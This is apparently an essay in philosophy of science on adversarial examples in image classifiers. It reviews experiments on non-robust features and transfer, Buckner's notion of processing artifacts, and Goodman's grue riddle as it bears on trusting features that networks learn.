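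I think this answer doesn't adequately address the clothing pictures, which contain no digits, but that its main point is right. The second network's accuracy on untouched, correctly labeled pictures shows that what it learned predicts the labels. Wallace's experiments do undermine the stronger claim that the second network independently discovered a pattern in nature. It learned from the first network's responses, and the first network had learned from people's labels.

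### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built a different kind of adversarial example. The usual search changes a picture in whatever direction moves one network toward the wrong label. Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design and added the condition that they still label the changed picture correctly. The search therefore had to avoid patterns the networks share and exploit peculiarities of the attacked network.

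The attack still worked 98.6% of the time, but a freshly trained network gave the new examples the same wrong label in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for examples made in the usual way. Nakkiran then repeated the retraining experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on the new examples gave untouched pictures their true label 2.5% of the time and the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned to match visible content to the shifted labels and had learned nothing about the true classes from the perturbations.

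Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile pattern to exploit. Each picture was all black or all white with a little noise, and a tenth of the pictures had the wrong label. A classifier for this task can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel value. Yet a network trained until it reproduced nearly all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but became fragile as it bent its decision boundary around the mislabeled pictures.

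Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature excludes almost nothing. Adding a term that is zero on every natural picture but changes sharply under a perturbation turns any robust feature into a non-robust one, even though the two features agree perfectly on the data. Goh also describes such combinations in classifying non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formulas allow them, but argue that their experiment rules them out as the explanation. If the perturbations had altered only the added term, the second network would have learned nothing that worked on unaltered pictures.

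Little disagreement remained over the main objection. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that as long as some do, fixing the accidental faults of networks will not eliminate adversarial examples.

The share of each kind seems to depend on the size of the perturbation. Crawford and colleagues trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and measured how much each adversarial example changed the copies' answers. They classed an example as a bug if the answers hardly changed. By their most generous threshold, 64.3% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 were bugs when perturbations were limited to 1/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. They also repeated both retraining experiments with shifted labels. Training on standard perturbations gave 33.4% accuracy on untouched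 pictures, and training on perturbations made by Nakkiran's method gave 7.8%.

The measure assumes that copies of a network rely on the same features, so a useful feature that only one copy had learned would count as a bug. Still, another test supports the same conclusion. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recolored the pictures, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time, while about 86% of those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the original label.

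### Do the patterns help with anything else?

Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help a network predict labels, but doubt that this makes them useful in a deeper sense. They compared the usual training with labels to three kinds of training without labels, in which the network learns to match two altered versions of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They trained networks in each way on collections of pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same kind of training reached on ordinary pictures.

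On CIFAR-10, the robust collection scored at least 0.79 with every kind of training, while the non-robust collection scored as low as 0.31. In the original experiments, training with labels alone gave the two collections similar scores, 0.85 and 0.82. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training, not "real" features.

The toy case suggests another reading of this finding. There, the shift accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in each number, so a network trained to reconstruct pixels loses almost nothing by ignoring it, while a network trained to predict the label can use it to go from chance to 97% accuracy. The shift predicts the label equally well in both cases, but only training to predict the label favors learning it. The finding therefore does not refute the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that the patterns predict labels.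 It matters more for whether the patterns are concepts, because a concept should be useful in other tasks, and these patterns seem to be of little use in them.

The patterns also predict less well when conditions change. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mislabeling experiment on five collections of small medical images. The second network reached 59.2% accuracy on images of tissue, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, where chance is 50%. When the images were blurred, made noisy or similarly distorted, its accuracy fell to only slightly above chance on every collection except the X-rays. The experiment used only random labels, so some of the accuracy on undistorted images may come from the robust features that Goh worried about.

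Even on undistorted photographs, a pattern that predicts the label on average will sometimes point to the wrong one, as it does for 3% of the toy pictures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures. On 10.0% of them, an ordinary network was right and an adversarially trained one was wrong. On another 4.3%, only the adversarially trained network was right. When the researchers filtered the fine detail out of this smaller group, the ordinary network got 31.8% of the pictures right. Some improvement was expected, because they had selected pictures that this network got wrong, so any change could only help. They also transplanted the fine detail into other pictures, where it produced the same wrong label in 0.17% of cases. The detail evidently had its effect only in combination with the rest of its own picture, so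 it is hard to regard it as an independent sign of the wrong class.

### Shared features and transfer

Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by proposing that different networks learn the same non-robust features from the same kind of data, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network should fool the others. To test this, they trained networks of five designs on the mislabeled collection they had made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from that collection, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of that design. Five designs are a small sample, but Nakkiran's examples also fit the trend, since they neither transfer nor help a new network learn.

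Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between networks trained with labels, even when their designs differed, but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways. This also fits the explanation if the kind of training largely determines which features a network learns.

Recent results make it less clear that the features networks share are the invisible ones. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore non-robust features, so if those features were responsible for transfer, adversarial examples made on such a network should transfer badly. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that they transfer better, and attributes this to the networks' reliance on whole objects, which many other networks also use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the parts of a picture where different classifiers are most sensitive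 to attack. The overlap was near zero between ordinary classifiers and consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, and transfer followed the same pattern. Both studies support the idea that attacks transfer when networks share features, but a person might recognize some of those features.

### A predictive pattern and its content

The definition of usefulness relates a function of the pixels to the labels, so a pattern could be useful even if no network had ever been built. The retraining experiments show that networks can learn such patterns and that perturbations made in the usual way alter them. The experiments do not establish which part of a network responds to a pattern or what else that part does, and Freiesleben's requirements for representing a concept call for both.

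The labels don't settle the matter either, because here too they all name human categories, from "bird" to "pneumonia". The toy classifier, like the altered panda, leaves open what is being represented. If one of its units becomes active whenever the average of the 3,072 numbers exceeds the background value, that unit could represent cats or slight extra brightness, and a retraining experiment would give the same result either way.

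## Artifacts: a third option between real pattern and noise

Buckner proposes that at least some non-robust features are artifacts, rather than random noise or real properties of the thing photographed. An artifact, in his sense, is a systematic and reproducible pattern that a processing method produces when it interacts with the world. Artifacts often carry useful information, but they can mislead people who don't know where they come from. Most of the debate about the retraining experiments considered only the other two possibilities. Critics thought that non-robust features were noise that a network had fitted by accident, while defenders thought they were real patterns, part of what Ilyas and colleagues call the "inherent geometry of the data".

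"Artifact" has a technical meaning here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an artifact as an object someone made intentionally for a purpose, such as a tool, but notes that experimental scientists also use the word for results that do not come from the natural phenomena under study.

### Useful patterns that are not in the scene

Buckner accepts the evidence against the noise view from the retraining experiments and from transfer. If each network had fitted random noise, the same examples would be unlikely to fool different networks. But he denies that a pattern must be a real property of the object just because it helps predict the label.

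*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), an earlier and longer version of the argument, gives lens flares as an example. These are the rings and streaks that appear in a photograph when the camera points toward a bright light. They indicate the light's position and strength, but the scene itself contains no rings or streaks, and their appearance depends on the lens's diameter and filters as much as on the light.

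The brain can produce such patterns too. Some people with migraines see an aura, a jagged arc that spreads outward from a blind spot over 30 to 45 minutes. During a research stay in Germany, Buckner had auras only on one cycling route, in a forest where sunlight flickered through the trees. In that period, an aura was a perfect sign that he had been riding through this forest on a sunny day. But the flickering light produced the arc by setting off a disturbance in his visual cortex, so the arc was not a feature of the forest.

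A network passes a picture through many layers, each transforming the output of the one before. Buckner considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the signals in the late layers contain artifacts that help predict the label. He does not show that any particular non-robust feature is an artifact. He also warns against assuming that a pattern is an artifact just because people can't perceive it, since the extra colors that birds see in plumage are real, and the patterns that AlphaFold uses may be too. He thinks scientists could lose something by discarding such patterns and could go wrong by trusting them blindly.

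The stage at which a pattern arises also matters. In the toy case with 3,072 numbers, the slight shift that distinguishes cats from dogs is in the picture before any network processes it, so it can't be an artifact of the network. It could be an artifact of the camera if, for example, someone photographed all the cats with one camera and all the dogs with another. A retraining experiment would not reveal this, because the second network would learn to use the shift whether it came from the animals or the cameras.

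### The Gibbs phenomenon

Buckner's most precise example comes from signal processing, where engineers often approximate a signal by adding up sine waves. They call the sum a Fourier series. Consider a square wave, which switches back and forth between −1 and 1. With N sine waves, the approximation at time t is

S(t) = (4/π) · [ sin t + (1/3) sin 3t + (1/5) sin 5t + … + (1/(2N − 1)) sin (2N − 1)t ]

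The signal jumps from −1 to 1 at t = 0 and has a period of 2π. Each wave is faster and weaker than the one before, and in most places the sum gets closer to the signal as N grows. Halfway between two jumps, where the signal is 1, the sum is 1.063 with five waves and 1.003 with 125.

Near the jump, however, the sum overshoots. With five waves, it peaks at 1.182, a twentieth of a period after the jump. With 125 waves, it still peaks at 1.179, one five-hundredth of a period after the jump. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump but never lowers it below about 1.179.

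Someone who has only the sum but knows N can work out exactly when the jump occurred, because the peak always comes 1/(4N) of a period after it. But if they took the peak for the height of the original signal, they would get a value 18% too high. Buckner sees the same combination in non-robust features, which predict the label but may mislead in other respects.

Five sine waves of these sizes do add up to 1.182 at that moment, so the overshoot is not an arithmetic error. It appears because smooth waves describe a sudden jump poorly.

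### What people can do once they know the origin

A train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower as it moves away. A listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect could conclude that the horn itself changes pitch. Suppose the horn vibrates 400 times per second (400 hertz) and the train travels at 30 meters per second. Sound travels at about 343 meters per second, so the listener hears 400 × 343 / (343 − 30) = 438 hertz before the train passes and 400 × 343 / (343 + 30) = 368 hertz afterward. A listener who knows the theory can calculate the train's speed from these two pitches without knowing the horn's true pitch. Weather forecasters also use Doppler shifts to estimate speeds.

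Knowing the origin of an artifact can also help people remove it. Early generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic pictures, often left a grainy checkerboard pattern in their output. Buckner reports that researchers traced this pattern to an operation called deconvolution, which builds a large picture from a small grid of numbers. Each number in the grid contributes to a patch of pixels, and the next number contributes to a patch a fixed step further along. If the patches are three pixels wide and the step is two pixels, neighboring patches in a row overlap at every second pixel, so the pixels alternately receive one contribution and two. In two dimensions, a pixel receives one, two or four. Resizing the grid and then applying an ordinary convolution reduces or eliminates the pattern. Where the checkerboard remains, it helps people recognize fake pictures.

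Removing an artifact can also create a new one. *When remediating one artifact results in another* (Colaço, 2024) describes a case from brain imaging. Researchers had found that in children, activity is strongly correlated between nearby brain areas and weakly correlated between distant ones, and that this pattern changes as they grow up. They then discovered that head movement in the scanner has a similar effect, raising many short-distance correlations and lowering many long-distance ones. When they accounted for movement, the developmental pattern usually disappeared.

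The researchers already knew about head movement and thought they had corrected for it by realigning the images. But movement also disturbs the magnetic signal, which realignment does not repair. They therefore developed stricter corrections, such as automatically deleting suspect frames, and these left a new artifact in the data, caused by the subjects' breathing. According to Colaço, this happened because a correction alters the experimental arrangement and may affect more than its intended target. Similarly, a design change that suppresses one unwanted feature in a neural network might bring out another.

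### Who makes the mistake

An artifact, unlike a misperception, need not involve a mistake. Someone who takes a rope for a snake is wrong about the rope. A lens flare is a real product of lens and light, and a viewer is wrong only if she takes it for something else, such as a glowing object in the scene.

Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, goes further by defining experimental artifacts as unsound conclusions that researchers draw from data they wrongly trust. One of her cases is the mesosome, which biochemists thought for some years was a new structure inside bacterial cells. The structure they saw under the electron microscope was really there in the samples, but their method of preparing the samples had produced it. Their mistake was to infer that bacteria contain mesosomes.

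On Feest's account, an overshoot that everyone interprets correctly is no longer an artifact, because nobody draws an unsound conclusion from it. Buckner and Colaço would still call it one. Colaço defines an artifact as a stable aspect of data that comes from something other than the target of the study. Their usage has the advantage of separating the pattern from what people conclude from it.

Suppose that GoogLeNet's early layers turn the faint static in the altered panda picture into strong activity in some late unit, much as a Fourier series turns a jump into an overshoot. If the unit represents a pattern in the signal, there is no error until a person reads "gibbon" as a report about the animal. If it represents "gibbon", the network itself makes the error, and the artifact explains how. Buckner's account is compatible with both descriptions.

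A reading can be both an artifact and a misrepresentation. The thermometer's reading on the sunny wall is an artifact of where it hangs, and is also wrong given what the thermometer is for. People trained GoogLeNet to name the animal in the picture, so by that standard its final label is wrong, whatever its internal units represent.

Buckner questions even this, writing in the longer version of his argument that adversarial examples are usually artificial, so there is usually no fact about what they really depict. This is true of the evolved images that resemble television static, but the panda image began as a photograph of a real panda. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, Buckner (2021) adds that an inkblot may look like a duck without appearing to be one. Networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels and are not trained to distinguish looking like something from being it, so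 a strange label may be a correct judgment of resemblance. This again fits the evolved images better than the panda, which looks no more like a gibbon after the change than before, at least to a person who has time to look.

### Wanted and unwanted artifacts

Buckner admits that "artifact" is hard to define. Engineers often reserve the word for unwanted patterns introduced by processing, so whether a pattern counts as an artifact depends on the purpose. He imagines someone using a Fourier series to analyze a heart's electrical signal. The overshoots in the series might help to distinguish the phases of the heartbeat, because they emphasize sudden changes. But they could lead to a serious mistake if the aim were to measure the voltage to set a pacemaker.

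His other example is the reboot of *Star Trek*, in which one fan counted 721 lens flares. The director, J.J. Abrams, wanted them there to suggest a future too bright for the camera to contain. Buckner concludes that these flares are not artifacts. But they still fit his causal definition, since a lens and a light produced them in the usual way (apart from any that Abrams added by computer). It seems clearer to keep the causal definition and ask separately whether anyone wants the pattern.

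WashU's *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result* explains how the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen define an artifact. Something other than the object of study must interfere in the causal chain that leads to the data, and what counts as interference depends on what the researcher wants to learn. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles in a sonogram. An anatomist treats the sparkles as artifacts because nothing in the kidney sparkles, but to a medical researcher they show that something is scattering the sound waves.

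In the technical version that Colaço quotes, an artifact must also break or weaken the correlation between the data and the target. A useful non-robust feature correlates with the label by definition, so it is not an artifact for someone who only wants to predict the labels of ordinary photographs. The same feature behaves like an artifact for a security engineer, who has to expect altered photographs in which the correlation reverses. A zoologist who wanted to know how pandas differ from gibbons would first have to find out whether the feature comes from the animals or from the way people photograph them.

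Dan-Cohen became interested in artifacts through a dispute at a laboratory in Princeton. Researchers there had made something new out of biological parts without knowing exactly how, and they argued that they didn't need to know. A reviewer called their result an artifact. Ilyas and colleagues were in a similar position, since they could show that certain patterns predict labels but could not describe the patterns. Buckner's view is closer to the reviewer's, since he would treat a pattern that looks like an artifact with suspicion until someone has a theory of its origin.

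### Ensembles and containments

One of Buckner's recommendations is to classify non-robust features by type, and he takes a first distinction from Goh. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, studied linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values. For these, the effect of an attack is easy to calculate:

usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε × non-robustness

A feature's non-robustness is how much an attacker can lower it per unit of ε. Because features are rescaled to a variance of one, a sum that hardly varies from picture to picture gets a large multiplier, which also magnifies the attacker's changes.

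Goh first examined a standard set of linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. None was both useful and non-robust. The features made of fine detail were less robust than the others, but also less useful. Goh then found two ways to combine features into one that is both useful and non-robust.

An ensemble combines many weak features. Suppose a picture contains 100 numbers with independent noise, each with a variance of one and a correlation of 0.1 with the label. Their sum averages 10 in one class and −10 in the other, and its standard deviation over all pictures is about 14.1. Dividing the sum by 14.1 gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.71. An attacker who lowers every number by ε lowers the sum by 100ε and this feature by 7.1ε.

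A containment mixes a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. Suppose the robust feature has a usefulness of 0.9 and a non-robustness of 1. The useless feature is unrelated to the label and has a standard deviation of 0.05, so rescaling it to a standard deviation of 1 multiplies it by 20. If the two features are uncorrelated and depend on different pixels, their sum has a variance of 2, and dividing the sum by the square root of 2 brings the variance back to 1.

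| Feature | Usefulness | Non-robustness | Usefulness under attack, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak number | 0.10 | 1.0 | −0.10 |
| Ensemble of 100 weak numbers | 0.71 | 7.1 | −0.71 |
| Robust feature | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Useless feature | 0.00 | 20.0 | −4.00 |
| Containment of the robust and the useless feature | 0.64 | 14.8 | −2.33 |

The ensemble and the containment are both useful on ordinary pictures, but their usefulness turns negative under attack. Taking apart the containment yields a robust feature that is better than the mixture in every respect, while taking apart the ensemble yields only weak numbers. The toy case with 3,072 numbers was an ensemble. Goh notes that no concise definition of a robust feature yet separates the two types, although the retraining experiment with shifted labels does so in practice. Engstrom and colleagues agree that finding a better definition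 is important future work.

Buckner suggests that a mature science might keep ensembles but should regard containments as unwanted artifacts, because a better feature is always available. He describes an ensemble as robust, but Goh calls it non-robust. The example supports Goh, because the ensemble loses all its usefulness at an ε of 0.1, just as a single weak number does. This doesn't affect Buckner's reason for discarding containments, but it means a science relying on ensembles would remain vulnerable to adversarial attack.

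The distinction between ensembles and containments also does not determine which features are artifacts in the causal sense, because it describes how a feature is composed, not what caused it. If the shift in the toy case came from using two cameras, the ensemble would be an artifact. But the useless part of a containment could be a real property of the animal, such as its age, that is irrelevant to the label.

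### Buckner's three divisions

Buckner proposes to sort the features that networks learn in three successive steps:

1. Separate the features that reliably predict from those that do not. Researchers already do this by testing a network on data they kept out of its training.
2. Divide the predictive features into those that people can understand and those they cannot.
3. Divide the predictive features that people cannot understand into artifacts and patterns that are in the data but that only non-human processing can detect.

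In the second step, he equates the features people can understand with the robust ones, but the two groups differ. In the toy case, for example, the average counted as robust against a weak enough attacker, yet nobody could have seen it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives another reason to doubt this step. It argues that the non-robust features behind seemingly meaningless perturbations rely on the same underlying patterns that more robust features capture, and it uses this connection to make adversarial examples that transfer well. If so, a feature may be fragile and hard to recognize even though it draws on a familiar pattern.

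The third step looks for artifacts only among the features that people cannot understand. But people can easily see lens flares and checkerboards, and radiologists know the image flaws that helped networks predict race from heart scans. An artifact can be both visible and robust, so it would make sense to ask where every predictive feature comes from, including those that look natural.

Buckner doesn't think scientists must give up a feature just because they can't grasp it. Philosophers look for explanations that are easy to grasp, but they also look for precision, factual accuracy, fit with established theory and insensitivity to background conditions. An inscrutable feature might have enough of these qualities to be worth using, and so might an artifact for some purposes.

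### Comparing many methods

Buckner recommends using triangulation, a method from sociology, to tell artifacts from patterns in the data. Sociologists often have no fully trustworthy method, so they investigate a question in several ways and give more credence to an answer that keeps coming up. Machine-learning researchers could similarly train networks of many designs on the same data. A feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artifact of any one design.

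The philosophers of science Kuorikoski and Marchionni explain that this can work because each way of producing data has its own likely errors and biases, and using several ways controls for them. The methods must therefore not share the bias in question. In the Gibbs phenomenon, for example, an engineer might check the height of the overshoot by repeating the calculation with every number of waves from 5 to 125. All 121 calculations share the same bias, so they would all put the height between 1.179 and 1.183, which the signal never reaches. Averaging the successive sums, instead of using only the last one, produces no overshoot. The engineer could also notice that the peak moves toward the jump as the number of waves increases, whereas a real bump in the signal would stay in place. This supports Buckner's warning that researchers need some idea of what produces an artifact to know what to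 vary.

Nakkiran had already made a limited comparison of this kind, using ten extra networks to find adversarial examples that exploit the quirks of a single one. The comparison can separate one network's quirks from what the group has in common. But because all of the networks were ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10, it can't show whether the common part comes from the objects in the photographs, the networks' design, or the way people collected the photographs. Using more varied designs would only help identify the effects of design. For example, if all the cat photographs came from one camera, networks of every design could learn to recognize that camera.

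Transfer between designs is some evidence against an artifact of one design, but adversarial examples transfer less often between designs than within a design family. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, examples made on a convolutional network by a standard method fooled another convolutional network about four times as often as they fooled a vision transformer. Part of what the two convolutional networks share may therefore come from convolution, although the transformer may also fail to learn some real patterns that they detect.

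Philosophers also disagree about how much support varied evidence provides. Heesen, Bright and Zucker argue that researchers who are unsure which method is best do better to combine several than to pick one, even if only one is appropriate. *Against methodological gambling* finds this plausible when the results agree, but points out that in some probabilistic models, more varied evidence does not always support a hypothesis better. For networks, results may disagree more often than they agree, and then researchers can't use triangulation to decide which design to believe.

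### Artifacts in human vision

People usually check a network's answer by looking at the picture themselves, but human vision produces artifacts too. In 2015, people online disagreed about a photograph of a dress, which some saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. The visual system corrects colors for the lighting, so the same image can look different under different assumptions about the lighting. Buckner observes that when someone creates such an image artificially, there may be no correct answer about the dress's color.

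Agreement among people doesn't prove that their perceptions are free of artifacts, since their eyes and brains are built alike. Buckner connects this with the philosopher John Locke's distinction between qualities that several senses can detect, such as shape, and those that depend on one sense, such as color. Checking one sense against another resembles triangulating between methods. Immanuel Kant worried that even shape and number might depend partly on how the human mind works, in which case comparing human senses wouldn't reveal it.

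One argument that networks see the world in an alien way is weak because the pictures it relies on may be partly artifacts of the method used to make them. Researchers generate these pictures to activate a unit as strongly as possible, as Olah and colleagues did for curves. For Google's Inception network, this kind of method produced strange hybrids such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds". Buckner's *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* reports that the method gives similarly strange pictures when researchers apply it to neurons in a live monkey, so the hybrids are poor evidence that the network has features unlike those of animals. The monkey experiment does not establish that the features are the same, because one method could make two different systems look alike.

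### Changing the pattern to see what else changes

Buckner suggests another test for artifacts: intervene on the pattern and see whether anything else changes. Medication that stopped his aura would have had no effect on the forest. If biologists could make a protein fold in a particular way by altering an interaction fingerprint, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is not a mere artifact. Even color can pass the test, since a darker surface absorbs more heat from the sun. Buckner does not make this test a strict requirement, because some sciences may have to settle for patterns that hold up across many situations but that they cannot intervene on.

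An adversarial attack changes only the photograph, so it is not such an intervention and can't show whether a fine pattern is an artifact. Erasing the panda's ears from the photograph would also leave the animal unchanged, even though its ears are real. To find out whether the pattern belongs to the animal, someone would have to photograph the same panda with other cameras and in other light, then change its fur and photograph it again.

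## Goodman's riddle and which features deserve trust

Suppose the new photographs showed that the fine pattern does come from the panda's fur. A zoologist would still have to decide whether to expect it in pandas nobody has photographed. The usual inference is that since every panda so far had the pattern, the next one will too. In *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this kind of inference fails for some categories and that it is hard to say which. Buckner thinks researchers who ask whether science should rely on non-robust features face a similar problem.

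### Green and grue

Some generalizations gain support from an observed case, while others of the same form do not. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to believe that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to believe that the other men are.

Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how serious this difficulty is. Given some future time t, a thing examined before t is grue if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue. If people examine a thousand emeralds before t and find them all green, all thousand are also grue. Suppose the next emerald is first examined after t. If we generalize from "green", we expect it to be green, but if we generalize from "grue", we expect it to be grue, which now means blue.

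Buckner paraphrases Goodman's definition of grue as "green before time t or blue after time t", which can suggest that a grue emerald changes color at t. Goodman's definition doesn't require any emerald to change color. The two hypotheses differ only about emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the tie exact. Let G be the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, R the hypothesis that all are grue, and E the finding that the thousand examined emeralds were green:

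P(G | E) / P(R | E) = [P(E | G) / P(E | R)] × [P(G) / P(R)]

Both hypotheses guarantee E, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and observing the thousand emeralds doesn't change the odds of G against R. Anyone who favors green after seeing them must already have favored it before.

Goodman extends the problem beyond emeralds with the word "emerose", which applies to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far has been grue, which seems to support the prediction that roses examined after t will be blue. With a suitably defined word, the same observations can support any prediction about anything.

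### Why "artificial" is no answer

Most people first object that the definition of "grue" mentions a time, and that a scientific term shouldn't refer to any particular time or place. But a ban on such references is hard to formulate. "All grass is green" is equivalent to "All grass in London or elsewhere is green", so a rule against every hypothesis that can be restated with a place name would exclude every hypothesis.

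It also doesn't help to say that "green" is basic and "grue" is defined in terms of it. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. The four words then relate as follows.

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green things are | grue | bleen |
| Blue things are | bleen | grue |

Whether grue and bleen or green and blue look artificial depends on which pair a speaker learned first. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would need the table to learn our words, and would define "green" using a date: a thing is green if it is grue when examined before t and bleen otherwise.

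Background knowledge seems more promising, but Goodman points out that it is itself made up of generalizations, so it faces the same problem. For example, we know that samples of a material usually have the same conductivity, and that men in a room usually differ in how many older brothers they have. But the evidence that fits "things of the same material conduct alike" also fits "things of the same material, or on the same desk, conduct alike". To explain why observations of iron support predictions about zirconium but not about the objects on a desk, we already need to know which of these two generalizations deserves support.

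### Habit and natural selection

Goodman's own answer is entrenchment. People have used "green" in a great many predictions and "grue" in almost none, so when the two conflict and the evidence is equal, Goodman favors the prediction that uses "green". This describes what people do but is a weak justification for it because, as Buckner observes, the habit might be a historical accident. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, a 1965 critique, argues that entrenchment is inadequate even as a solution to the riddle Goodman set.

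To explain the habit, the philosopher W. V. Quine argued in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds" that every learner needs some inborn standard of similarity. In one of his examples, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will then respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If all things seemed equally similar, the animal could never form a habit.

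Quine thought that natural selection had tuned this standard, and he remarked that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. But he gave it only a limited role. *Evolution Quotes* (Evolving Thoughts, 2012) reprints a passage in which he describes a move away from the "immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" toward one determined by scientific hypotheses. A whale looks like a fish, for example, but biologists group it with bats and cows. Even color has little place in fundamental physics, though it matters a great deal to the eye.

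The evolutionary answer has a gap if t is still in the future. All our ancestors lived before t, when every green thing they examined was also grue. An animal that sorted its food by grueness would have eaten the same meals as one that sorted by color, so selection could not have favored one over the other. One can reply that grue-sorting would take more complicated machinery, but this reply relies on the theory of evolution, which itself rests on induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, Quine accepted this sort of circularity because he thought philosophers have no standpoint outside science from which to justify it.

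### Strange categories and hidden cues

Anyone can see an emerald's color and look up when somebody examined it. Grue is strange only in how it combines these facts. A concept can therefore be arbitrarily strange without depending on any signal that people miss.

In the toy case with 3,072 numbers, by contrast, nobody can see the slight shift in the average, but it indicates whether the picture shows a cat or a dog, two kinds that the animal ancestors Quine describes could have told apart. Recognizing cats by this shift doesn't require a new category of animal, just as recognizing them by a DNA test doesn't. If the features behind adversarial examples are like this shift, they give no reason to think that the network sorts the world as a speaker of "grue" would.

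Goodman's riddle still applies to hidden cues, because "pictures with a high average show cats" is a generalization too. The retraining experiment with shifted labels even presented a network with a real choice of this kind, since the faint patterns and the visible shapes both fitted the training labels. A person would have generalized from the shapes. The network relied more on the faint patterns, which proved the better guide to new pictures. (The experimenters had chosen the labels so that the human habit would fail, so this is no evidence that the network's habits are better in general.)

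The closest counterpart to grue in that debate is the combination Nakkiran described. It differs from a plain robust feature only on altered pictures, much as grue differs from green only after t. Buckner instead compares grue to containments, which he calls gerrymandered in the same way. But a containment predicts less well on ordinary pictures than the robust feature inside it, so the data already count against it. Grue is different because no observation before t counts against it.

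### Buckner's fork in the road

Adversarial attacks do not fool people, so Buckner infers that non-robust features are not natural in Quine's sense, meaning that people have no inborn tendency to notice them. He points out that Quine never showed that such features are unfit for science. Quine was a pragmatist who trusted our sense of similarity because it had worked, and he expected mature sciences to "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity piecemeal".

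Networks might give science a second starting point. Human inquiry began with the features that mattered to our ancestors and slowly moved beyond them, whereas a network can search a much wider range of features from the start. Buckner thinks even Quine would probably welcome this if it led to better prediction and control.

A network does begin with some standard of similarity, though. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), from the files of Stanford's AI laboratory and apparently by the computer scientist John McCarthy, counts natural kinds among the philosophical problems that AI must evade rather than solve. Training on labeled pictures seems to evade this one, because nobody has to tell the network which pictures are alike. But the network's design and training procedure still make some rules easier to learn than others. Engineers also select the designs that do well on test pictures.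 This selection has the same gap as the natural selection in Quine's account, because it can't favor one rule over another if they differ only on pictures nobody has tested.

### A good record and a sealed box

If a sealed detector has lit up for a thousand emeralds and stayed dark for every sapphire, it may be responding to green or to grue, and no trial before t can settle which. Opening the detector might settle it, because a grue detector would need a clock and some record of what people had already examined. A speaker of "grue" would describe those parts differently but would still find them in the grue detector.

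Predictive success alone therefore justifies using a feature only in cases relevantly like the ones already tested, and Goodman found it hard to say what makes cases relevantly alike. Inspecting a feature can help by showing what it depends on, and so where it is likely to fail. This matters in practice for networks because their test pictures usually come from the same collection as their training pictures, so testing on them is like examining more emeralds before t. For example, the patterns that worked on Mouton and colleagues' medical images mostly failed once the images were blurry or noisy.

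How much this matters depends on what the feature is for. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, reads Goodman as claiming only that some kinds are relevant to some purposes. He notes that philosophers tend to call a kind natural if it is profound or, in Quine's word, "cosmic", although polymer science and forestry have kinds that serve them well. Similarly, a fine pattern might be a good basis for sorting a photo library but a poor one for a theory of how pandas differ from gibbons.

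### Explaining with features that nobody grasps

Buckner considers useful features that people could never grasp, even with special training or an augmented-reality headset. He expects that explanations based on them would never give us the satisfying feeling of understanding that many philosophers regard as the goal of science. He suggests that the physicists who sided with Niels Bohr on quantum mechanics might not mind.

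The feeling of understanding is probably the smaller loss, since people can also have it about false explanations. Someone who understands the Doppler effect can also work out what would happen if the train stopped or the listener started running. A person with an accurate but inscrutable program could run it on those cases, but would have trouble telling which of its predictions to trust.

Buckner hopes that other explanatory virtues can make up for some of this. They do so unevenly:

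- **Precision.** Inscrutable features can do very well here. AlphaFold's first competition entry improved accuracy by 15% over the full set of test proteins.
- **Factual accuracy.** This depends on what people take the feature to show. The overshoot in a Fourier series gives the right time for a jump and the wrong height.
- **Fit with established theory.** It is hard to derive a feature from chemistry or optics, or to notice that it contradicts them, if nobody can state what the feature is.
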